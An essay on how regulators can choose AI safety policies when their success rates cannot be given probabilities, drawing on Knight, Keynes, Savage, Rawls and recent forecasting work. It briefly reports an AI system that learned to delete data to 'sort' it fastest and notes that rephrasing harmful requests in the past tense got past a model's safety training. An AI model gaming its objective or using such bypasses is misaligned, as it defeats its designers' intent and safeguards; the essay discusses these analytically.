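# Regulating AI when the effects of safety measures cannot be given probabilities

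## What it means for a policy to have no known success rate

Much of the debate over regulating artificial intelligence concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that future systems could escape human control. Governments and developers have proposed many safety measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents to an authority, guarding models against theft and halting development when a model crosses some threshold. Most of these measures began as voluntary promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published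 or updated such promises in 2025. A few jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have begun to write parts of these measures into law.

A lawmaker weighing one of these measures will want to know its success rate, meaning the probability that adopting it prevents the harm it targets, compared with not adopting it. For most AI safety measures, nobody has that figure. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, partly because few incidents are on record. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) partly attributed the lack of evidence to a shortage of shared metrics for judging safeguards over time. The problem of choosing without such figures is much older than AI, and economists and philosophers have developed a vocabulary for it.

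### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) gave the word "risk" a narrow meaning that is still in use: the decision-maker knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Sometimes the probabilities can be calculated, as with a perfect die, but more often they come from records. A state fund that insures many houses against fire cannot predict which ones will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many will and can set its premiums accordingly. Knight borrowed another example from the champagne trade, where a steady share of bottles burst in the cellar and the producer treats the breakage as an ordinary cost.

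Under Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Knight thought this usually happens because the situation is nearly unique, so nobody can collect similar cases and count how often each outcome occurred. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave the prospect of a European war as an example and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." A government deciding that year whether to build air-raid shelters could name the outcomes but had no record of comparable decades from which to calculate the odds.

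Uncertainty is "pure" if the decision-maker knows nothing about the probability, and "bounded" if they know only that it lies in some range. Suppose a pesticide would expose five million people, and toxicologists can say only that each person's chance of fatal poisoning is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000. The regulator should expect between 100 and 500 deaths, and has no basis for preferring any figure in between. If the range is narrow enough, the regulator can for practical purposes treat bounded uncertainty as risk, as though the probability were known. A range from 1% to 99% is hardly better than pure uncertainty.

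Deep uncertainty is a broader idea that includes disagreement. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. In a port city planning flood defences for the end of the century, engineers may favour different models of sea-level rise, and residents may disagree about whether a wall is worth losing the waterfront. Better data might help the engineers agree, but it would not resolve the residents' disagreement about values.

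Under ignorance, the decision-maker cannot even list the possible outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI puts regulators in this position, because many of the possible harms have not occurred and nobody has thought of them. Their policy example is terrorism insurance. A United States law requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, and one official exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Once someone has imagined such an attack and written it down, underwriters can start to argue about its likelihood and cost, although the description does not supply a probability. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to repeatedly write such scenarios for AI. Their argument is strongest when applied to everything AI might do. When a rule targets one named harm, such as an epidemic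 that someone starts with AI assistance, regulators face Knightian or deep uncertainty about that harm, even if there are other harms nobody has imagined.

Somebody can always be found to name a number, and this can make uncertainty look like risk. Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) gives an example from the 1912 American presidential campaign. That August, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against a victory by Wilson at 60%, by Taft at 30% and by Roosevelt at 20%. These rates add up to 110%. A broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would collect 110 for every 100 of cover, pay out 100 and keep the difference whichever of the three won, so the rates did not have to be anyone's reasoned estimate of the election. Keynes concluded that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that sometimes we cannot even say which of two is larger. Not everyone accepts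 this, but it is hard to dispute that quoting a probability is different from measuring one.

### The danger and the remedy

A policy's success rate is the probability that it prevents a harm that would otherwise occur. People often confuse this with the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Knight observed that any deliberate action rests on a "twofold inference" about what would happen if we did nothing and what our action would change. If *p* is the probability of the harm without the policy and *s* is the policy's success rate, adopting the policy lowers the probability of harm from *p* to *p* × (1 − *s*), a reduction of *p* × *s*.

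Either number can be unknown while the other is known. Suppose *p* is 1% and *s* is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The policy then reduces the danger by between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points. A health agency faces this kind of uncertainty when it has an untried drug for a familiar disease. If instead *s* is 90% and *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the policy reduces the danger by between 0.09 and 9 percentage points, and all of the uncertainty is about the danger. In an extreme case from AI, a developer who deletes the only copy of a model makes its misuse almost impossible, even if no one could have said how likely misuse was.

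People arguing about AI policy often infer one number from the other. Someone who believes that catastrophe is likely may conclude that a proposed law is worth passing, but if the law does nothing, *s* is zero and so is the benefit, however large *p* may be. Just as often, someone who considers the danger speculative concludes that the measure would not work.

One study of biological risk kept the two questions apart. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for the year 2028. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. The researchers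 then added a package of countermeasures: AI companies would protect their models against "jailbreaking" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%. Dividing the drop by the starting point gives an implied success rate:

(1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 0.68, or 68%.

This number is useful, but it is a judgement. Nobody has observed the package's effects in a world where half of non-experts can make influenza, and dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what any single expert believed. There is also some reason to be cautious about the panel's foresight, because most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation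 found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

Evidence can narrow estimates of a risk without showing how much a policy would reduce it. The group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's skill at laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of the probability of an outbreak moved into a notably narrower range after they learned the results and saw each other's forecasts. Most also lowered their estimates slightly. The trial did not test a law or a safeguard, so it could not show how much either would help.

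If two policies target the same danger, *p* multiplies the success rate of both, so it does not affect which of them prevents more harm. A government that has no idea how dangerous AI is can still choose between two remedies, provided it knows their success rates. Its doubt about the danger mainly affects whether to act and how much to spend. But *p* and *s* are not always independent. A more capable model may be both more dangerous and harder to control, in which case a high *p* tends to come with a low *s*.

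### Where a success rate comes from

In medicine, a trial can establish a success rate. For example, researchers give a vaccine to 1,000 people and withhold it from 1,000 similar people. Over the next year, 30 vaccinated people and 50 unvaccinated people fall ill. The vaccine has prevented 20 of the 50 illnesses expected without it, so its success rate is 40%. Measuring this rate requires many cases and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the vaccine. The result is a guide to the following year only if the virus and the population stay much the same.

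A new AI rule may have none of these. The shortage of repeated cases is worst for catastrophes, which many of the proposed rules are meant to prevent. If a country adopts a rule and no catastrophe follows, that does little to show the rule worked, because people would expect the same outcome if it hadn't. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with drug safety. When a regulator worries that a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how to record it, and the open question is how often it happens. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such cases. The evidence is better for AI harms that are already common. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, whereas for risks from future capabilities researchers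 rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A rule against AI-assisted fraud could have a measurable success rate long before a rule against AI-assisted pandemics does.

Comparison groups are also scarce, because a national law usually binds every developer in its scope on the same day and leaves no untreated group at home. Comparisons with other countries are of limited help, since companies sell the same few models across borders and a model from one country can do harm in another. Comparing companies that volunteered for safety measures with those that did not could mislead, because the volunteers may have been more careful to begin with. Knight warned against this kind of error with the example of American soldiers in the Philippines, who had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines was a healthier place, because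 the population at home included infants, the old and the sick, and the army did not.

Even an accurate measurement of a policy's success rate might be a poor guide once AI systems have changed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some existing rules decide which models need extra care by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question, which may weaken the link between the legal threshold and what the model can do.

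The success rate of an individual AI safeguard can be measured. A laboratory can send a model 10,000 harmful requests and count how many it refuses. But the resulting rate covers only the requests that the testers thought of. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training. The effect of a rule requiring such safeguards also depends on whether companies comply, whether determined users switch to a model that the rule does not cover, and whether the people who are refused could have done the harm at all. A policymaker could therefore have an accurate refusal rate and still be able to estimate the rule's effect only within a wide range.

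### A choice between two policies

In a simplified example, a government can fully fund only one of two safety policies, which target the same danger and cost the same. The chosen policy averts 100 units of harm if it succeeds and none if it fails. The units may stand for lives, money or any other measure of loss.

| | Success rate | Harm averted on average |
|---|---|---|
| Policy K | 40% | 40 units |
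| Policy U | unknown, between 10% and 90% | between 10 and 90 units |

The figures are invented. Policy K stands for a measure with a track record, like the vaccine above. Policy U stands for a new measure whose effect experts can only estimate as a range, with no evidence favouring one part of the range over another. U therefore involves bounded Knightian uncertainty, as defined earlier. The averages describe what would happen over many adoptions, but on any single occasion each policy averts either 100 units or none. Because U's range starts above zero, the example does not cover policies that might make matters worse.

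Reasonable decision rules lead to different choices between funding K and funding U. The choice resembles the bets on urns of coloured balls that Daniel Ellsberg used to test how people treat unknown odds. The founders of the subject, writing before Ellsberg, did not settle how to make it. Knight thought that for someone considering a single decision on its own merits, it made no practical difference whether the uncertainty was measurable. Keynes observed that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had properly calculated the probabilities, though he did not think they had.

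Four views of the choice have serious defenders. The most traditional view is that the policymaker should use their best judgement to assign a probability to U's success anyway, then fund whichever policy averts more harm on average. Others hold that when probabilities are missing and the stakes are catastrophic, the policymaker should guard against the worst outcome, as the maximin rule does. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty tend to look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures even if it is the best in none of them. The fourth view is that governments should wait for evidence before they regulate. Critics reply that the evidence may come too late, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

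## The case for assigning probabilities anyway

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief. A person can hold such a belief about any event, including one that can happen only once, and should revise it as evidence comes in. A policymaker who lacks a measured success rate can therefore still judge how likely a policy is to succeed. The rule for using that judgement is to maximise subjective expected utility. The policymaker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by their own probability for it, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

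### The odds implied by a choice

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this view its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He set out conditions that any reasonable person's preferences between options should meet. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result when some event does not occur, the choice between them should depend only on what they give when it does. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, and were maximising the average value.

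An observer can in principle work out an official's probabilities by offering bets. Suppose the official can bet either that Policy U will succeed or that a ball drawn from an urn of 100 will be red, with the same prize for winning either bet. The official prefers to bet on U when the urn holds 40 red balls, and on the urn when it holds 60. The official's probability for U must then lie between 40% and 60%, and further bets would narrow the range. Funding decisions can be read in the same way. An official who calls U's success rate unknowable and instead funds Policy K, which works 40% of the time, has acted like someone who thinks U's rate is below 40%. The economist Milton Friedman concluded in 1976 that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was not valid, writing, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event."

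Bayesians argue that if every choice implies odds, officials should state those odds so that others can check them. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. The adviser also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the power grid, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. These numbers contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the adviser's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the adviser had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely".

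The political theorist Jon Elster objected in 1983 that acting on such numbers may still be unreasonable. A political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on it. Savage's proof does not answer this objection, because it concerns only consistency. Two officials can meet all of his conditions even if one puts U's chance of success at 20% and the other at 80%. They will fund different policies, and the theory does not show which of them is right. The conditions are also open to dispute, since many people in experiments prefer known odds in ways that violate the sure-thing principle.

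### Treating every rate as equally likely

When an official has no evidence favouring one success rate over another, the traditional answer is to treat them all as equally likely. This is called the principle of insufficient reason. For Policy U, it makes every rate from 10% to 90% equally likely. Each rate below 50% has a counterpart the same distance above it, so the average is 50%, and U averts 50 units of harm on average. K averts 40, so the official should fund U. The width of the range doesn't affect this comparison, so a range from 49% to 51% would lead to the same choice.

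Critics call the principle arbitrary, since lacking a reason to think the rates unequal is different from having a reason to think them equal. The difficulty becomes obvious when someone describes the same ignorance in another way. Doctors often report how many patients they must treat for one to benefit. By that measure, U needs between 1.1 and 10 adoptions per success. If every number in that range is equally likely, the average success rate is

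ln(9) / (10 − 1.11) ≈ 0.25, or 25%,

and K wins. Most of the range now lies above 2.5 adoptions per success, which is the same as a rate below 40%. Keynes, who renamed the rule the principle of indifference, raised a similar problem about the volume and density of a substance: treating all values of one as equally likely means treating values of the other as unequally likely.

Savage's theory does not require the principle, and a Bayesian can reply that officials are rarely so ignorant. They may know that similar rules have usually fallen short of expectations, and should then give low rates more weight. But even a moderate adjustment can change the answer. If the likelihood falls in a straight line from its peak at 10% to zero at 90%, the average rate is 36.7%, and K is again the better choice.

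The 50% estimate for U is also based on so little evidence that a single result could change which policy looks better. Suppose a comparable country adopts U first and the policy fails there. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, weights each possible success rate *s* by the chance of failure at that rate, 1 − *s*. The average for U drops from 50% to 39%, just below K's 40%. A success would have raised it to 61%. K's estimate comes from a long record, so one more failure would barely change it. A Bayesian can therefore distinguish a well-supported estimate from a poorly supported one. The distinction doesn't affect a final decision between K and U, but it matters a good deal if the government can learn more before deciding.

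### Deciding without an exact figure

Breakeven analysis sometimes lets an official avoid choosing a probability. The official works out how effective a policy must be to justify its cost, then asks whether the policy is likely to be more effective than that. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million, and analysts can say only that its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can count against regulation. If some use of AI costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would do more harm than good.

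In the choice between K and U, the breakeven rate is 40%. If experts could narrow U's range to between 45% and 90%, they could choose U without agreeing on anything else, because every rate in that range is above breakeven. The actual range includes 40%, so someone still has to judge whether U's rate is above or below it. This is easier than making an exact estimate, since experts who put the rate at 55% and at 80% can agree to fund U.

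Deciding whether to have a policy at all is harder, because the breakeven success rate depends on the size of the danger. A rule pays for itself if the chance of the harm (*p*) times the rule's success rate (*s*) times the size of the harm exceeds the rule's cost. Take a rule that costs $100 million and targets a harm of $10 billion. If the harm has a 5% chance of occurring, the rule must succeed at least 20% of the time. If the chance is 2%, it must succeed at least half the time, and the 68% success rate implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel would leave some room for error. If the chance is below 1%, even a perfect rule costs more than it saves.

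The method fails when neither the costs nor the benefits have useful limits. A long halt to AI development might prevent a disaster or nothing, and it might mean forgoing cures for major diseases or very little. If the costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars, either could be larger, and an official who wants to decide by expected value must go back to estimating probabilities.

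### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept in principle that a unique event can have a probability. But they object that a state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that forecasters of AI extinction cannot supply one.

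One way to justify a probability is by past frequency. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which set it picks. For extinction caused by AI, the suggested reference classes include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

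Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

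Past records are a poor guide for policymakers deciding whose forecasts of very rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as ten thousand times more likely than it is. Their scores differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and by about 0.01 points on each. Averaged over all questions, the better forecaster leads by roughly 0.0001 points, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 points. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart reliably.

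That figure is much lower if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then affects both. About 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if they all concerned events with less than a 1% chance. Skill at judging rare events can therefore be measured in fields that have many of them, such as insurance claims or machine failures. The argument still holds for human extinction caused by AI, which has no past cases to score.

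All of this concerns *p*, the probability of the harm. A reader commenting on the AI as Normal Technology essay pointed out that estimating an intervention's effect requires a baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no natural baseline, because developers already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them. The problem is smaller for a single rule, whose baseline is whatever companies would do without it. There may also be better reference classes for *s* than for *p*, since governments have long required tests of aircraft and medicines, although AI differs from both.

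Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers make predictions anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a claim about a policy's success rate, and without a number or a range nobody can tell how strong it is. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common expressions of likelihood, their answers varied widely.

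The defenders also point out that governments already have to judge dangers with almost no comparable past cases. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but officials still have to consider whether sending arms to an ally makes another use more likely. The defenders value forecasts on such questions partly for how they change. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd put the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, about two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article predicting that it would not.

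This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but Russia had already invaded Ukraine in 2014 and its troops were visibly massing at the border, so forecasters had much more to go on than they do for an AI catastrophe. The reply is most convincing as a case for stating numbers openly, so that people can find contradictions and see where they disagree. It does less to meet the demand for public justification, because an openly stated number may still be a guess.

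### What forecasters have a record of predicting

There is plenty of evidence that people can forecast short-term questions with skill, and AI systems now can too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity, citing a small sample of the company's own client work. It also notes that Metaculus's contest questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

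A typical question in the spring 2026 round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Skill at answering such questions could help a regulator predict how many companies will publish a safety plan by a deadline. A forecast of a policy's success rate is harder to check, because a new rule rarely has a comparison group.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to get around this problem by rewarding each forecaster for predicting what other careful forecasters will say, so that organisers don't have to wait for an outcome. Researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies, among other topics, and obtained forecasts as good as those from conventional scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but doubt that the method would work for AI extinction. It relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they put in more effort, and where there is little evidence to find, they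 may instead converge on an already published number.

Forecasts about AI itself have been unstable, even over months. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts later at the end of 2025, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’*. It moved them earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

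Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts sharply. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect that AI systems that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected such systems soonest, had previously thought there was only a 50% chance of their arriving before 2029.

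A Bayesian can defend this record. Surprising evidence should change people's minds, and an event with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one surprise does not show that the model was badly calibrated. But legislators face a serious practical problem, because a law drafted around the August forecast would have been out of date before most parliaments could vote on it. Outsiders also have trouble checking the new forecast, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The forecast is about the danger, not the success rate of any safety rule.

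### Recording ignorance separately

A single probability does not show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from filling gaps in that evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that analysts report the two separately, using Dempster–Shafer theory, an established branch of mathematics. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how likely is a star on the next roll?

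The answer depends on what the question means. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, which Lohn calls "belief". Two sides definitely lack a star, so up to four could have one, and the "plausibility" is 4/6. The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, or 2.5/6 (about 42%) if you assume that each hidden side has an even chance of having a star. Belief and plausibility don't require any such assumption about the hidden sides.

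Lohn records the situation as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. The probability, if one is needed, is C / (C + N). A 25% chance of catastrophe could therefore come from someone who thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from someone who knows almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. A policymaker might reasonably respond to these very differently, perhaps by commissioning research in the second case.

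A Bayesian can also represent ignorance by spreading probability over many possible rates, as in the example of U failing in another country. Lohn objects that the Bayesian must then choose a particular shape for the spread, such as treating every rate as equally likely, and that the evidence rarely justifies the choice.

Analysts must also make assumptions when they combine triplets from several experts. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, the two views don't conflict, and the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the views conflict. One standard rule discards the conflict and gives a belief of 4.2%. Another reclassifies it as ignorance and gives 3%, with a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an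 important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than belief. He recommends that analysts keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

Lohn applies the triplet to catastrophes, but it works equally well for a policy's success. C is then the certainty that the policy would prevent the harm, and N the certainty that it would not. Policy K has a known success rate, so its ignorance is zero. For Policy U, the evidence guarantees success and failure rates of at least 10% each, and the remaining 80% is ignorance.

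| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy K | [0.4, 0.6, 0] | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Policy U | [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Policy U ranks above policy K on probability and plausibility but below it on belief. An official who compares them by belief is ranking them by the lowest success rate that the evidence allows.

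## The case for guarding against the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An official who follows it ranks policies by the lowest success rate that the evidence allows. Policy K averts 40 units of harm on average, while Policy U might avert as few as 10, so the official funds K. The top of U's range does not affect the choice, so the official would still fund K if U's success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

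Few people would use maximin for everyday decisions, and its defenders recommend it only when nobody has reliable probabilities and some possible outcomes are intolerable. Several legal scholars think regulating AI meets both conditions.

### What counts as the worst outcome

Either policy can fail completely on any single occasion, so their worst outcomes are identical and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Maximin favors K only if the official treats an average, here a guaranteed 40% chance, as an outcome in its own right.

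Describing the danger differently can reverse the choice, so that precaution favours a policy without a track record. Suppose the government can fund either a vaccine that prevents ordinary outbreaks 40% of the time or an untried safeguard against engineered pandemics. The vaccine does nothing against an engineered virus, while the safeguard has somewhere between a 10% and a 90% chance of stopping one. An official who regards an engineered pandemic as the worst case will fund the safeguard, because even a 10% chance of stopping it is better than none.

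*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines a form of precaution that favours familiar options. A regulator compares a well-understood option, K, with an unfamiliar one, U, which could have outcomes that nobody has listed. If most of these surprises are unpleasant, a calculation based only on the listed outcomes makes U look better than it is. Suppose U beats K by 10 units across the listed outcomes, and the regulator gives the unlisted ones a weight of 0.2. K is the better choice if it would beat U by more than 50 units whenever a surprise occurred, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. However, someone has to estimate how far K would beat U after a surprise, and a new safety measure could also bring pleasant surprises. For example, a reporting rule meant to prevent cyberattacks might reveal unrelated faults in the same models.

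### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they should make sure the worst position was acceptable. Rawls did not think the rule suited most decisions. It made most sense to him when three conditions held together:

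1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to build a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against serious threats before scientists have established how likely they are. In his example, option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the danger of being shot, but if you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably choose A.

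Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block any activity by imagining a catastrophe. He thought climate change met all the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. He saw a reasonable case for applying the principle to genetically modified crops as well. Jon Elster had earlier argued for maximin in the case of nuclear power, provided the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. The crop and nuclear examples are less convincing now because precaution had greater drawbacks than it seemed to. Restricting modified crops can deny very poor people cheap food, and nuclear plants generate electricity without carbon emissions.

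Gardiner's critics doubt that his principle fits even the cases he chose. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of separate precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that Rawls was describing a thought experiment, in which one person chooses between two well-defined options and doesn't know the odds because Rawls stipulated it. A government choosing a climate policy doesn't know in detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like, and strict rules may drive factories abroad or bring to power an opposition that abandons climate policy. A government restricting AI would face similar difficulties, since developers can move abroad and voters can turn against the rules.

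### Whether AI meets the conditions

AI catastrophes lack reliable probabilities, and Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list them all. But without probabilities, it is harder to say which threats are realistic. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, points out that people might accept a 0.01% chance of a nuclear plant accident but not a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory. Setting these thresholds correctly requires numbers, and an official who has numbers might as well use them to weigh costs against benefits.

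Defenders can answer that evidence sometimes shows that a threat is real without establishing its odds. Glaciologists know that the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse irreversibly and raise the sea by about 3.3 metres, but not exactly how much warming would trigger it. There is no comparable evidence that 5G phone masts cause disease. The evidence for the threat of an AI-assisted biological attack resembles that for the ice sheet's collapse, because scientists know what steps an attacker would have to take and can test whether a model helps with them.

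Loss of human control over AI is harder to classify. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson, who thinks such a loss is realistic, cites small failures that have already happened. In one, researchers trained a system to sort data quickly, and it learned to delete the data because that was quickest. Such cases show that AI systems can pursue goals their designers did not intend, but not that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

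Extinction, or a pandemic that kills millions, is clearly an outcome people can hardly accept. But maximin also requires one option to have a better worst case than the others, and there may be no such option. In Phillips-Robins's example, an official asks which policy would rule out a disastrous pandemic. None would, so the policies share the same worst case and maximin cannot rank them.

The problem is worse when a measure's success rate is unknown. If a safety rule might have no effect, the worst case with the rule is the same catastrophe as without it, plus the cost of the rule. An official who applies maximin literally would then do nothing. The official can avoid this result by comparing the chances each option guarantees instead of final outcomes, as in the pandemic example above, but only if there is evidence that the success rate is above zero.

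Rawls's condition that the decision-maker care little about forgone gains is the hardest to meet. A long halt to AI development might mean giving up treatments for major diseases, and hardly anyone is indifferent to those. A duty to report serious incidents takes some staff time and perhaps reduces commercial secrecy, so it comes much closer to meeting the condition. Whether the condition holds therefore has to be judged for each measure, not for AI as a whole. It also fails for the choice between K and U. Funding K means giving up the possibility of averting 90 units on average instead of 40, and if the units are lives, any official should care about the other 50. Someone can follow maximin and fund K, but Rawls's argument doesn't support that choice.

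### Sunstein's objections and test

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that the rule would usually make people worse off, though it had some appeal when regulators lacked probabilities or when extreme outcomes were unusually common. Share prices show how common extremes can be. According to Phillips-Robins, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index of American shares between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict about 16%. An official who assumed a bell curve for pandemics or wars could badly underestimate the worst ones.

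Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing. One is that the argument is trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe and nobody needs a theory to explain why. Sunstein largely agrees. But real precautions are burdensome, and ruling out the worst pandemics might require everyone to stay at home indefinitely. The question is whether maximin makes sense when the burden is large.

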